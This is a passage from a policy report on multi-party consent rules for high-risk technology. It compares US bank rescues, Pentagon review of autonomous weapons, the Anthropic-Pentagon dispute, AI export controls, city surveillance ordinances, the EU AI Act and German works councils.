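| US banks, 2023 | Two boards and the Treasury secretary | About 2 days | Approved | No |
| Citigroup, 2008 | The same | 3 days to announce, almost 2 months to approve formally | Approved | Partly |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Nine of 15 and no veto | Almost 4 months | Approved | No |
| Iraq, 2003 | The same | No vote | Invasion | Yes |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | The same | 37 days | Approved | No |
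| First EU sanctions, 2022 | All 27 governments | 2 days | Approved | No |
| Frozen Russian assets, 2025 | All 27, until the legal basis changed | 9 days | Freeze extended | Disputed |
| Libya evacuation, 2011 | Majority of the Bundestag | No vote | Mission completed | No, because of the exception |

The number of parties only partly explains how quickly a body agrees. Twenty-seven EU governments agreed in two days, while the five permanent members of the Security Council failed for years to agree on Syria. This fits Tsebelis's point that an extra party slows a decision mainly when it wants something different from the others. A small committee could act faster than a legislature on System B, but its members would still disagree about System A if one member's party expected to be the target.

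**Shared information** helped the bank regulators, who could legally demand figures from the banks they supervised instead of taking a failing bank's word for its condition. An AI law could give every approving party the same live data from the power grid and the right to test System B in advance. With System A, the deployer would hold most of the evidence, so sharing it would not protect the parties from all making the same mistake.

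Aligned interests were probably the most important factor. Neither US party gains from a banking panic, and in 2023 other banks, not the officials who voted, bore the direct cost. By contrast, Russia wanted to protect Syria's government, and Hungary wanted oil. This supports the argument that cross-party consent would let System B through and stop System A. But the bank rescue also suggests that people agree easily when someone else will pay, so they might also approve System A if it mainly threatens people who cannot vote.

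**Prepared options** saved the EU time in 2022, while Wachovia's rescuers had to improvise a deal that collapsed within days. This contrast strengthens the case for approving System B in advance. But a crisis favors anyone who has a plan ready. The US Justice Department had sought some of the Patriot Act's powers before the September 11 attacks, and an agency could similarly keep System A ready for the next attack. System A's opponents should prepare an alternative too, such as a search limited to named suspects.

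**A bad default**, meaning a bad outcome if the parties don't agree, puts pressure on all of them. Without a deal, Wachovia would have run out of money on Monday, and American strikes might have followed if Russia had blocked the plan for Syria's chemical weapons. During a blackout, the same pressure would help System B get consent. The pressure is more dangerous when the deployer can choose when to ask. If an agency has had System A ready for months and requests consent only after an attack, the other parties should ask why it did not give them time to examine the software.

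## Approval rules for military AI and frontier models

Consent rules for AI are newer than those for wars and bank rescues, but a few already exist. One is Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012 and last revised in January 2023.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the current rules. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must all approve an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets by itself, before formal development. Three must approve it again before it enters operational use.

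| Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for policy | Under secretary for policy |
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The approvers must check that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also need results from realistic tests and evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change enough to fall outside the original approval.

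Weapons need only the ordinary approvals if they attack only targets a person has selected, or if they use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The same exemption applies to weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or uncrewed vehicles, provided an operator supervises them and they fire at objects, not people. For bases and crewed ships, it covers only defense against attacks that are too fast or too large for people to handle unaided.

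This last exemption works much like advance approval for System B. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, so the Pentagon decided beforehand which defences could skip the senior review, based on conditions that engineers can check. However, the directive covers neither hypothetical system, because it excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts, so if one official refused to approve a weapon, another of the four could ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which criticises the directive as too weak, calls the waiver a significant loophole.

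### What is known about reviews

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the directive had not yet required a senior review of any weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that met them had received waivers. After the 2023 revision, officials declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). One expert at the department said that reviews had started but that the details were classified.

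The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. The Pentagon also hasn't announced that it refused to approve any such weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers stop bad weapons, improve them or approve everything they receive.

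Under three recent laws, the Pentagon must give Congress an explanation of any change to the directive within 30 days, an annual report until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notice of every waiver. The Pentagon has 30 days to report a waiver, with its rationale and expected duration, according to the statutory text on ETO Agora, a database of AI laws. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. Congress should be able to tell from these reports whether officials are overusing waivers, but it will learn of each one only after the deputy secretary has granted it.

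The most extensive reported military use of AI may never have reached the approvers. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Under the directive, a program that suggests targets to a human officer is not an autonomous weapon, however many it suggests. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House's draft of the annual defence bill would instead require guidelines for AI that recommends targets or plans operations.

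Officials have sometimes described the existing rule inaccurately. One told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". That term usually means that a person selects each target, but the directive plainly allows weapons that work without this step. It requires human judgment about how and where to use a weapon, and an officer can exercise that judgment before switching the weapon on.

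### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also promises to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December.

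Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared the Pentagon would move too fast, so he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the update. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons but thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would put the present review process into statute. The bill would require autonomous weapons to allow a person to supervise them and stop an attack, and it would forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of the text comes from two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it, so the parties can agree on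 at least some limits. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December.

Putting the review into statute would matter because, as Forethought points out, the Pentagon could rescind its own directive at any time.

### Four approvers and one administration

As written, the directive requires unanimous approval at both stages of senior review. The approvers have different jobs and separate staffs, so one may notice a fault the others missed. If three officials judged as well and as independently as the five reviewers discussed earlier, at each stage they would approve only 2.7 per cent of bad weapons, but would also block almost half of the good ones.

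But all the approvers serve the same president. The three under secretaries, and the deputy secretary who grants waivers, are political appointees whom the president can dismiss. The vice chairman is a military officer with a fixed term, but the president can remove that officer too. If the president wanted a weapon for use against domestic opponents, no other party or branch of government would have to agree.

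Fear of dismissal also makes approvals less informative. Suppose an official who privately thinks a weapon is bad approves it anyway half the time. Each official would then approve 65 per cent of bad weapons and 90 per cent of good ones. If half the proposed weapons are good, three approvals would give odds of less than 3 to 1 that a weapon is good, compared with 19 to 1 if the officials voted honestly.

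The review therefore guards reasonably well against faulty engineering but poorly against abuse of power. Even catching faulty engineering depends on good evidence. The Senate bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against realistic enemies, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

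In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes what followed. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked the Pentagon how it was using the model, and officials began to worry that the company might restrict some missions. The Pentagon then asked AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

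Anthropic offered to adapt its policies but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current AI models were too unreliable to control them.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label usually associated with suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. He also told the department to bar its contractors from working with Anthropic, and gave the Pentagon up to six months to switch to other products. The war with Iran began the next day, so the reported use of Claude there came after the president's order. Relying on a product in combat is hard to reconcile with treating its maker as a security threat, although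 replacing software in the first hours of a war would have been difficult.

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March the California judge, Rita Lin, granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a government action while the case continues. On 8 April the appeals court refused Anthropic's request to suspend the government's action in the case before it. The Congressional Research Service concludes that this ruling undid the injunction. But the cases were separate, so the ruling may have left one of the government's measures in force while the injunction still blocked others.

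O'Keefe notes that the dispute was still going on in May. In June, the president's memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. National security agencies must now ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two White House advisers. According to the introduction to an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, the contract rule is largely seen as a response to Anthropic. Even if Anthropic wins in court, the next supplier to refuse a military use will risk losing its contract.

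### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Anthropic's refusal fell short of a full veto because the Pentagon could buy a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the president's order. OpenAI said the agreement included limits on the same two uses, but critics replied that these limits mostly restated existing law.

An AI company may not know when the government has broken the company's limits on how its models can be used. Forethought notes that government contracts often prohibit AI companies from keeping data on how officials use their models. Anthropic reportedly had to ask about the Maduro operation, which suggests that it knew little on its own about what its customer was doing.

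Refusing could have cost Anthropic far more than a contract worth at most $200 million. Amazon and Google provide much of Anthropic's computing power and are also defence contractors. A strict ban on their working with Anthropic might have threatened its ability to run its models for any customer. Few companies would accept that risk over a contract clause, so the government's response may deter other companies from refusing, even if a court later finds the response unlawful.

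Supporters of a supplier's veto can reply that somebody has to object until Congress legislates. As of April, it had not passed laws on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be. The developer has tested the model and may know its weaknesses better than a general does. Allowing "all lawful purposes" would also permit O'Keefe's version of System A, which combines lawfully collected information and obtains warrants for anything more. The June memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

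Part of the case against such a veto is that voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. A company might refuse consent for commercial or political reasons that it would rather not admit. If each supplier wrote its own rules of war, officers might have to follow different rules for each product. Soldiers might also die if a company switched off its model during a battle.

Much of this danger disappears if a company states its limits before it signs a contract and has no power to shut the system down during an operation. The Pentagon can then decline the terms and find another supplier in time. It also seems reasonable to let companies refuse to sell a product for a particular use, which is a much smaller power than deciding which uses the government may pursue at all. But a democracy should not depend on a company's principles to block System A, because those principles may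 change with the company's management or finances. It would be better for Congress to decide on the two disputed uses itself.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Companies can also agree to restrain each other. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into products such as the Bing search engine. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Both knew the technology and had their reputations at stake, but both stood to gain from a quick release. They have published little about how the board votes or what it has refused.

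The safety board's best-known case concerns a test in India in late 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing there. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out. A Microsoft spokesman told the newspaper that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023.

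In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey again reported, in *The Wall Street Journal*, that the test had used GPT-4 without approval. By this account, OpenAI's independent directors learned of it only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Hagey also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier told the directors that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

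Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in a 2024 interview that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an outside review had found that the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023 was not based on concerns about product safety. That finding about the dismissal doesn't settle whether the Indian test had approval.

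If the reports are right, the consent rule failed because Microsoft could deploy the model on its own. The board had no technical means of stopping it, such as the divided encryption that MacAskill proposes. A public register of approvals would have been simpler to set up than divided encryption. Anyone at either company could have seen in advance that the entry for India was missing, and the dispute about what Microsoft tested would have been much easier to resolve.

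### Early access and export controls

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. As the Lawfare article's title suggests, a voluntary arrangement comes close to a licence when the government can block an uncooperative company's product.

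Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials can impose them on a single company by letter, and US law exempts most such decisions from the usual rules on public notice and court review. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes this authority as an "opaque" power that the administration used as a "kill switch" on the models Mythos and Fable.

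The executive's main advantage is speed. If a released model turned out to help people make biological weapons, it would be dangerous to wait for the House, the Senate and the president to agree before stopping it. A body that must reach broad agreement may be good at refusing permission beforehand but bad at withdrawing a product already in use, since the product stays available while members argue.

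Secrecy is a more serious weakness. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the access framework. Multi-party consent does not guarantee openness, as the Pentagon's senior review and the Deployment Safety Board both show, but a vote in Congress would at least leave a public record of who had agreed.

The June order also shows the risk of abuse. The government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when it made the company withdraw its best models. The timing does not prove retaliation, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials had wider concerns. But without published reasons and evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a justified safety measure or a punishment, and other companies may decide it is safer not to criticise the government.

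Early access creates another conflict of interest. Forethought observes that parts of the government will get the newest models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The executive branch would therefore be checking a model for dangers while considering how to use it. If Congress had access at the same time, experts from both parties could test the model, and the government would be less able to exaggerate or conceal the model's capabilities.

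A compromise would let the executive stop a model immediately but require another body's consent to keep it off the market. Under a seven-day limit like the one in South Africa's rule on national defence, the June order would have expired on 19 June unless Congress or an independent panel had extended it. The models stayed unavailable for 12 days after that. The executive would keep most of its speed but would have to show its evidence to another body within a week.

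Beier and MacCarthy want Congress to replace the present arrangement with licences based on independent audits. A licence would take effect a fixed period after the company submitted its audit unless the government objected, as in US merger reviews. Officials could not block a model by ignoring the application. But if they lacked the staff to read every audit, a dangerous model's licence might take effect before anyone had read the audit.

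### Recording and protecting refusals

In November 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". They must also send each case to a central task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The motive is understandable, since unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases and a slow approval could leave a base undefended.

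But this treats every refusal as a possible mistake and leaves out the approvals that went wrong. An official who blocked an unsafe weapon would appear in the same record as one who blocked a necessary defence. The Senate committee's bill would help balance this by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses involving autonomous weapons and military AI. If the Pentagon reviewed both records together, it could begin to estimate whether its approval threshold was too high or too low.

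A useful register would also include refusals and waivers, with the reasons for each and the evidence available at the time. Much of it could remain classified, as long as congressional staff from both parties could read it. Publishing even the yearly totals would show whether senior reviewers had ever refused a weapon and how often the deputy secretary had waived the review.

Records won't help much if people are afraid to refuse. Congress could give at least one approver a fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause, although the courts may not allow this for officials who exercise executive power. Congress could also forbid the government to penalize a supplier for refusing, except by buying from another company. A company that declined to build System A would then lose the contract, but it would not risk losing its other customers.

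## Approval rules for police surveillance and workplace AI

Police departments and employers already need outside consent for many surveillance and AI systems. These systems are smaller than the Pentagon's, but far more of them have gone through an approval process, and much of the record is public.

### How the city ordinances work

More than 20 American cities have adopted versions of an ACLU model law, according to Wray's *Cities turn to privacy boards to rebuild trust* (2022). Under these ordinances, the police must get the city council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. New York City has a weaker law. Lawfare explains that its council can make the police report their tools but cannot reject them.

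*A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026), from the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, describes the steps for approving surveillance technology under the city's 2022 ordinance. A department first writes an impact report and a use policy, and holds a public meeting in every council district where it would use the technology. A volunteer board then advises the council. The council may approve the technology only if its benefits outweigh its costs, it will safeguard civil rights, and no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less. The council must vote again before a department uses an approved system for a new purpose or in a new place.

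Under the ordinance, if the volunteer advisers do nothing for 90 days, the police department can go to the council without their advice, so they can't block a system by stalling. But the department must stop using an existing technology if the council has not approved it within four meetings of first considering it.

The ordinances also have exceptions for urgent danger. San Francisco police can use unapproved technology in an emergency for at most seven days, and must report it afterwards. Oakland police have used their exception to fly drones. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC FEB. 6th AGENDA PACKET* (2020) lists a report on urgent drone flights just before a proposed drone policy, which suggests that officers were flying them before the city had agreed on any rules. Cities do not seem to publish totals for urgent use, so it is hard to tell how common it is.

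### What the councils approved

Outright refusals are rare. Oakland created the first permanent privacy commission, made up of nine volunteers, in 2016. The city's privacy officer told Wray that by 2022 the commission had approved almost every technology it had reviewed, though with conditions. For example, it supported the public works department's plan to use plate-reading cameras to catch people dumping rubbish, on condition that the police could not use the data. The city then listed violent crimes for which the department would have to give the police the data.

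The clearest refusals ban whole categories of technology. San Francisco and Oakland both prohibited city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, before the police had a particular system to defend.

Approval conditions only work if somebody checks that they are followed. The Oaklandside (2021) reported that Oakland's police had not audited their licence plate readers for 2016, 2017 or 2018, and had kept scans for two years when their own policy allowed six months. The commission recommended suspending the readers for two years, but a council committee told the police to produce the missing records instead. When the police still withheld some of them, the commission's chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city as a private citizen. Hofer has concluded that volunteers cannot do this work without an inspector general who can examine the data directly. Seattle had a privacy staff of 18, three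 of them working full time on its surveillance ordinance, but its chief privacy officer still called the work "a slog".

San Diego shows how much work a broad definition can create. Departments originally had one year to get their existing technology approved. By July 2023 the list had grown to about 300 items, none of them fully reviewed, according to StateScoop. The council then extended the deadline to September 2026 and narrowed the definition to leave out seemingly harmless items, KPBS (2023) reported. In 2024 it also exempted some security cameras, a police database and city staff on federal task forces, according to Courthouse News. Even so, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) show that 24 technologies in about 11 departments, including the library, were still pending in July 2026. Departments could use them in the meantime, so existing technology was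 allowed by default for up to four years.

San Francisco's voters loosened their city's rule for new technology too, by passing Proposition E in March 2024. It lets the police use a new system for up to a year before submitting a policy. They can then keep using it unless the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, votes the policy down. This is close to Britain's negative procedure.

An old approval can also become an excuse for a lax rule. San Francisco's police keep photographs of licence plates longer than police in other Bay Area cities do. They say a 2023 ordinance prevents them from changing this, but Solinsky Duryea (2026) notes in *Mayor's 'strong' policies leave police with Flock photos longer* that the supervisors who approved the ordinance can change it.

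DeGroff and Cahn's *New CCOPS on the Beat* (2021), an early assessment by critics of police surveillance, found that these laws appeared to give the public more insight into technology that many residents had not known about. Oakland's police had tracked phones with fake cell towers for ten years before they first explained this publicly, at the commission's second meeting. Disclosure is useful even when approval usually follows, because a council can't refuse technology it doesn't know about.

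### San Diego's licence plate readers

San Diego has twice switched off a surveillance network. In the first case, the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlight sensors to count traffic and find parking spaces. The police realised more than a year later that the lights contained cameras, and began using the footage in 2018. After a public outcry, the city switched the network off in 2020. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by the immigrant rights group PANA, describes this history.

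The second network had 500 cameras with plate readers from Flock Safety. The readers created a searchable record of every vehicle in view, much like System A but on a smaller scale. In November 2025 the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) advised the council to stop using them until the police corrected their annual report. A council committee unanimously set this advice aside a week later, 10News reported, and the full council reauthorised the readers in December. In June 2026 a majority voted to keep the contract.

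The majority then lost two members. Stephen Whitburn changed sides in October 2026, citing fears that the Trump administration was using the cameras in its immigration crackdown. In November, reports alleged that the police had used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo withdrew his support the same day. On 16 November the council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the programme. By noon the next day, all but two administrators in the police department had lost access.

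PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS report, reports that the vote took place under the ordinance's annual review, which the council president moved forward a month. The annual review gave members a regular chance to change their minds. But Mayor Todd Gloria could have vetoed the decision, and an override would have taken six of the nine members. Gloria had defended the license plate readers in October and gave way only after the allegations. As in Krehbiel's model of Congress, an executive's veto can protect an existing deployment.

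All the members were Democrats, so the city didn't need cross-party consent. But Whitburn feared what a president from the other party might do with the data, which resembles the argument for requiring such consent. The council had repeatedly approved the readers while that danger was hypothetical.

### Technology that never reached the council

In San Diego, the police themselves decided that Nova, a newer Flock product, needed no review under the city's ordinance. The privacy board therefore never saw it, as Axios' *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight* (2026) reports. The board has since asked for a say in deciding what counts as surveillance technology.

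New Orleans had a larger gap. In 2022 its council relaxed an earlier ban to let police use facial recognition in specific investigations of violent crime. Meanwhile, a private non-profit, Project NOLA, was running a network of more than 200 cameras. Its software compared passing faces with a list of wanted people and sent officers live alerts. Bolts describes the arrangement as informal, so the council had no purchase to approve.

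Police used the network's information for at least two years before pausing the alerts in April 2025, when The Washington Post was asking about them (Axios, *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI*, 2025). Agaro (2025), writing for EPIC, calls this a clear violation of the 2022 ordinance. The council then considered a new ordinance that would authorise live use. The ACLU later published emails suggesting that officers kept using the system despite the pause.

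Either the arrangement broke the law and the problem was enforcement, or the law covered what the police bought but not what someone else gave them. The 2003 restriction on Total Information Awareness also applied to components moved to other agencies, but a rule for System A would have to cover components moved to private suppliers too.

### Live facial recognition in the European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to respond to an imminent threat to life or a threat of terrorism, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* examines these exceptions.

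Even then, police need consent at two levels. National law must first permit the practice. A court or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance, and its decision is binding, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. In a justified emergency, the police can start at once but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and all results, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*.

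The two levels divide the work sensibly because a legislature can spend months debating which uses to allow, while a single judge can decide on an urgent request overnight. The deletion rule would also remove the list of suspects from a brief use of System A, though it could not undo an arrest officers had already made.

Under the exceptions, police may use the technology to confirm the identity of a "targeted" person. Verfassungsblog warns that this vague term could include people whom nobody suspects of a crime.

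The ban took effect in February 2025, and it still applies in any country that passes no law of its own. Countries can also choose a stricter or complete ban, as EDRi points out in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*. When Verfassungsblog published its analysis, Italy and the Netherlands still had no specific law on police use of biometric data. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public EU-wide count of authorisations, refusals or urgent uses. Article 5 is a good example of how to write an emergency exception, but there is little evidence yet of how police behave under it.

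Hungary shows the limits of relying on a legislature to approve police surveillance. In March 2025 its parliament voted by 136 to 27 to ban Pride marches and let the police identify participants with facial recognition. Rights groups argued that this would breach the EU's AI Act. Whether it does depends partly on whether the police match faces live or afterwards, because the Act's ban on live facial recognition doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. The vote would have met a two-thirds threshold in the 199-seat parliament, and the governing parties had enough seats to meet it without the opposition.

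### Works councils in Germany

Employees in German workplaces can elect a works council, which must agree before the employer introduces technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. A chatbot that records each employee's questions could therefore need the council's agreement.

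If the two sides cannot agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they choose an impartial chair together or, if they can't agree on one, a labour court appoints the chair. The chair votes only if a first vote among the members produces no majority. With two members on each side, a majority is three of five votes, so the chair decides whenever both sides vote as blocs. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides.

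This makes each side's veto temporary. A works council that demanded an unrelated pay rise might get nothing from the chair, so there is less to gain from holding out than in the US Senate. The board must settle how the employer may use the technology, which encourages it to set conditions rather than refuse. For example, it might let a call centre install software that analyses conversations but allow managers to see only each team's average results.

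The process can still take months, and urgency alone does not excuse an employer from it. German lawyers generally accept an exception only for an emergency such as a fire or flood. The process would be too slow for System B unless the power company had already reached an agreement.

### The Hamburg ruling on ChatGPT

In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court gave the first ruling on how these rights apply to ChatGPT, according to Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024). A medical technology company had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools and published guidelines for using them. Use was voluntary, and employees had to open private accounts at their own expense. The works council asked for a temporary injunction prohibiting the tools and requiring the company to remove the guidelines from its intranet (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

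The court refused because the employer had no access to the private accounts and so could not use them to monitor anyone. The decision would probably have been different if the employer had provided accounts whose records it could see.

The ruling makes sense if the only danger is surveillance by the employer. But private accounts don't stop an employee from pasting confidential information into a chatbot or relying on a wrong answer. As in New Orleans, a consent rule did not apply because an outside company controlled the technology. A rule for high-risk AI should therefore depend on what a system can do and whom it might harm, as well as on who holds the data.

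### Whether works councils slow adoption

In German data from 2016, which combine a survey of workplaces with employment records, workplaces with a works council had less digital technology on average. But works councils were associated with more of it where many employees did physically demanding jobs, perhaps because machines could take over some of the heavy work. This looks more like a useful filter, which blocks some kinds of technology and encourages others, than a rule that only blocks technology and lowers adoption everywhere.

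*Technologisation*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, uses survey data from 2015 to 2018, linked to employees' work histories, to compare plants with and without works councils. It found that robots raised productivity more in plants with a works council. The researchers suggest that works councils help employers choose suitable robots and make sure staff get proper training. Better-managed plants may also be more likely to have works councils, which would produce the same pattern.

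Robots and digital equipment also differ from recent AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* notes that workers' influence on AI adoption is still largely unstudied. *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany* (Kohaut and Schnabel, 2024) found that the share of private workplaces with a works council fell substantially between 2007 and 2022. Employees in workplaces without one have no collective veto over monitoring software.

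### Conditions, emergencies and deadlock

The three systems differ most in what happens when the parties disagree.

| | US cities | Live facial recognition in the EU | German workplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | City council, often after an advisory board | National legislature, then a court or independent authority for each use | Works council |
| Usual result | Approval with conditions; a few bans and shutdowns | Ban unless national law allows use; no public count of decisions | Agreement with conditions |
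| Urgent use | Allowed, with a report afterwards; no totals | Allowed, with a request within 24 hours; no public count | No general exception |
| How deadlock ends | Council majority decides; in San Diego, unapproved existing technology must stop | Refusal is binding | Conciliation board decides |

Oakland's conditions changed what officers could do with the data, so consent can be more than a formality even when there are few refusals. But the cities' advisers could only make recommendations, which the councils could ignore.

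The German solution to deadlock depends on an authority that both sides accept. A labour court can appoint a neutral chair because the employer and the works council are both subject to its rulings. Two parties in Congress could agree on a similar panel for System A, but they might fight over its chair as hard as they fight over judges. No court has authority over both the United States and China, so under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a chair could settle a dispute only if both countries chose to comply.

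### From streetlights to national systems

Mistakes with plate readers are serious for the people they harm, but a city can usually stop making them. San Diego removed almost all access within a day and arranged to delete any data that the police had not already saved as evidence. It is therefore reasonable to approve such a system by a simple majority and learn from the results. Nobody can reverse the release of a frontier model, so a record of mostly lenient approvals is a poor guide to that decision.

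Cities can also learn from each other. San Diego's councillors could draw on other cities' years of experience with plate readers, and the suppliers had many customers. The first version of System A would have no record of earlier use, so its reviewers would need to commission their own tests.

The practical failures are more directly relevant to national systems. Oakland's volunteers could not get complete records from their own police department, and San Diego's list grew faster than anyone could review it. Records would be even harder to get from a national agency, which would have more secrets and more lawyers. O'Keefe's proposal would avoid some of the backlog because it covers only a few areas of government work.

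The size of a deployment also affects how easily a government can withdraw its consent. If San Diego withdrew consent, its police could return to ordinary detective work the next morning. If a national government had replaced most of its investigators with System A, switching it off could leave thousands of crimes uninvestigated. Legislators who wanted to end its use might have to wait until the government had trained new staff.
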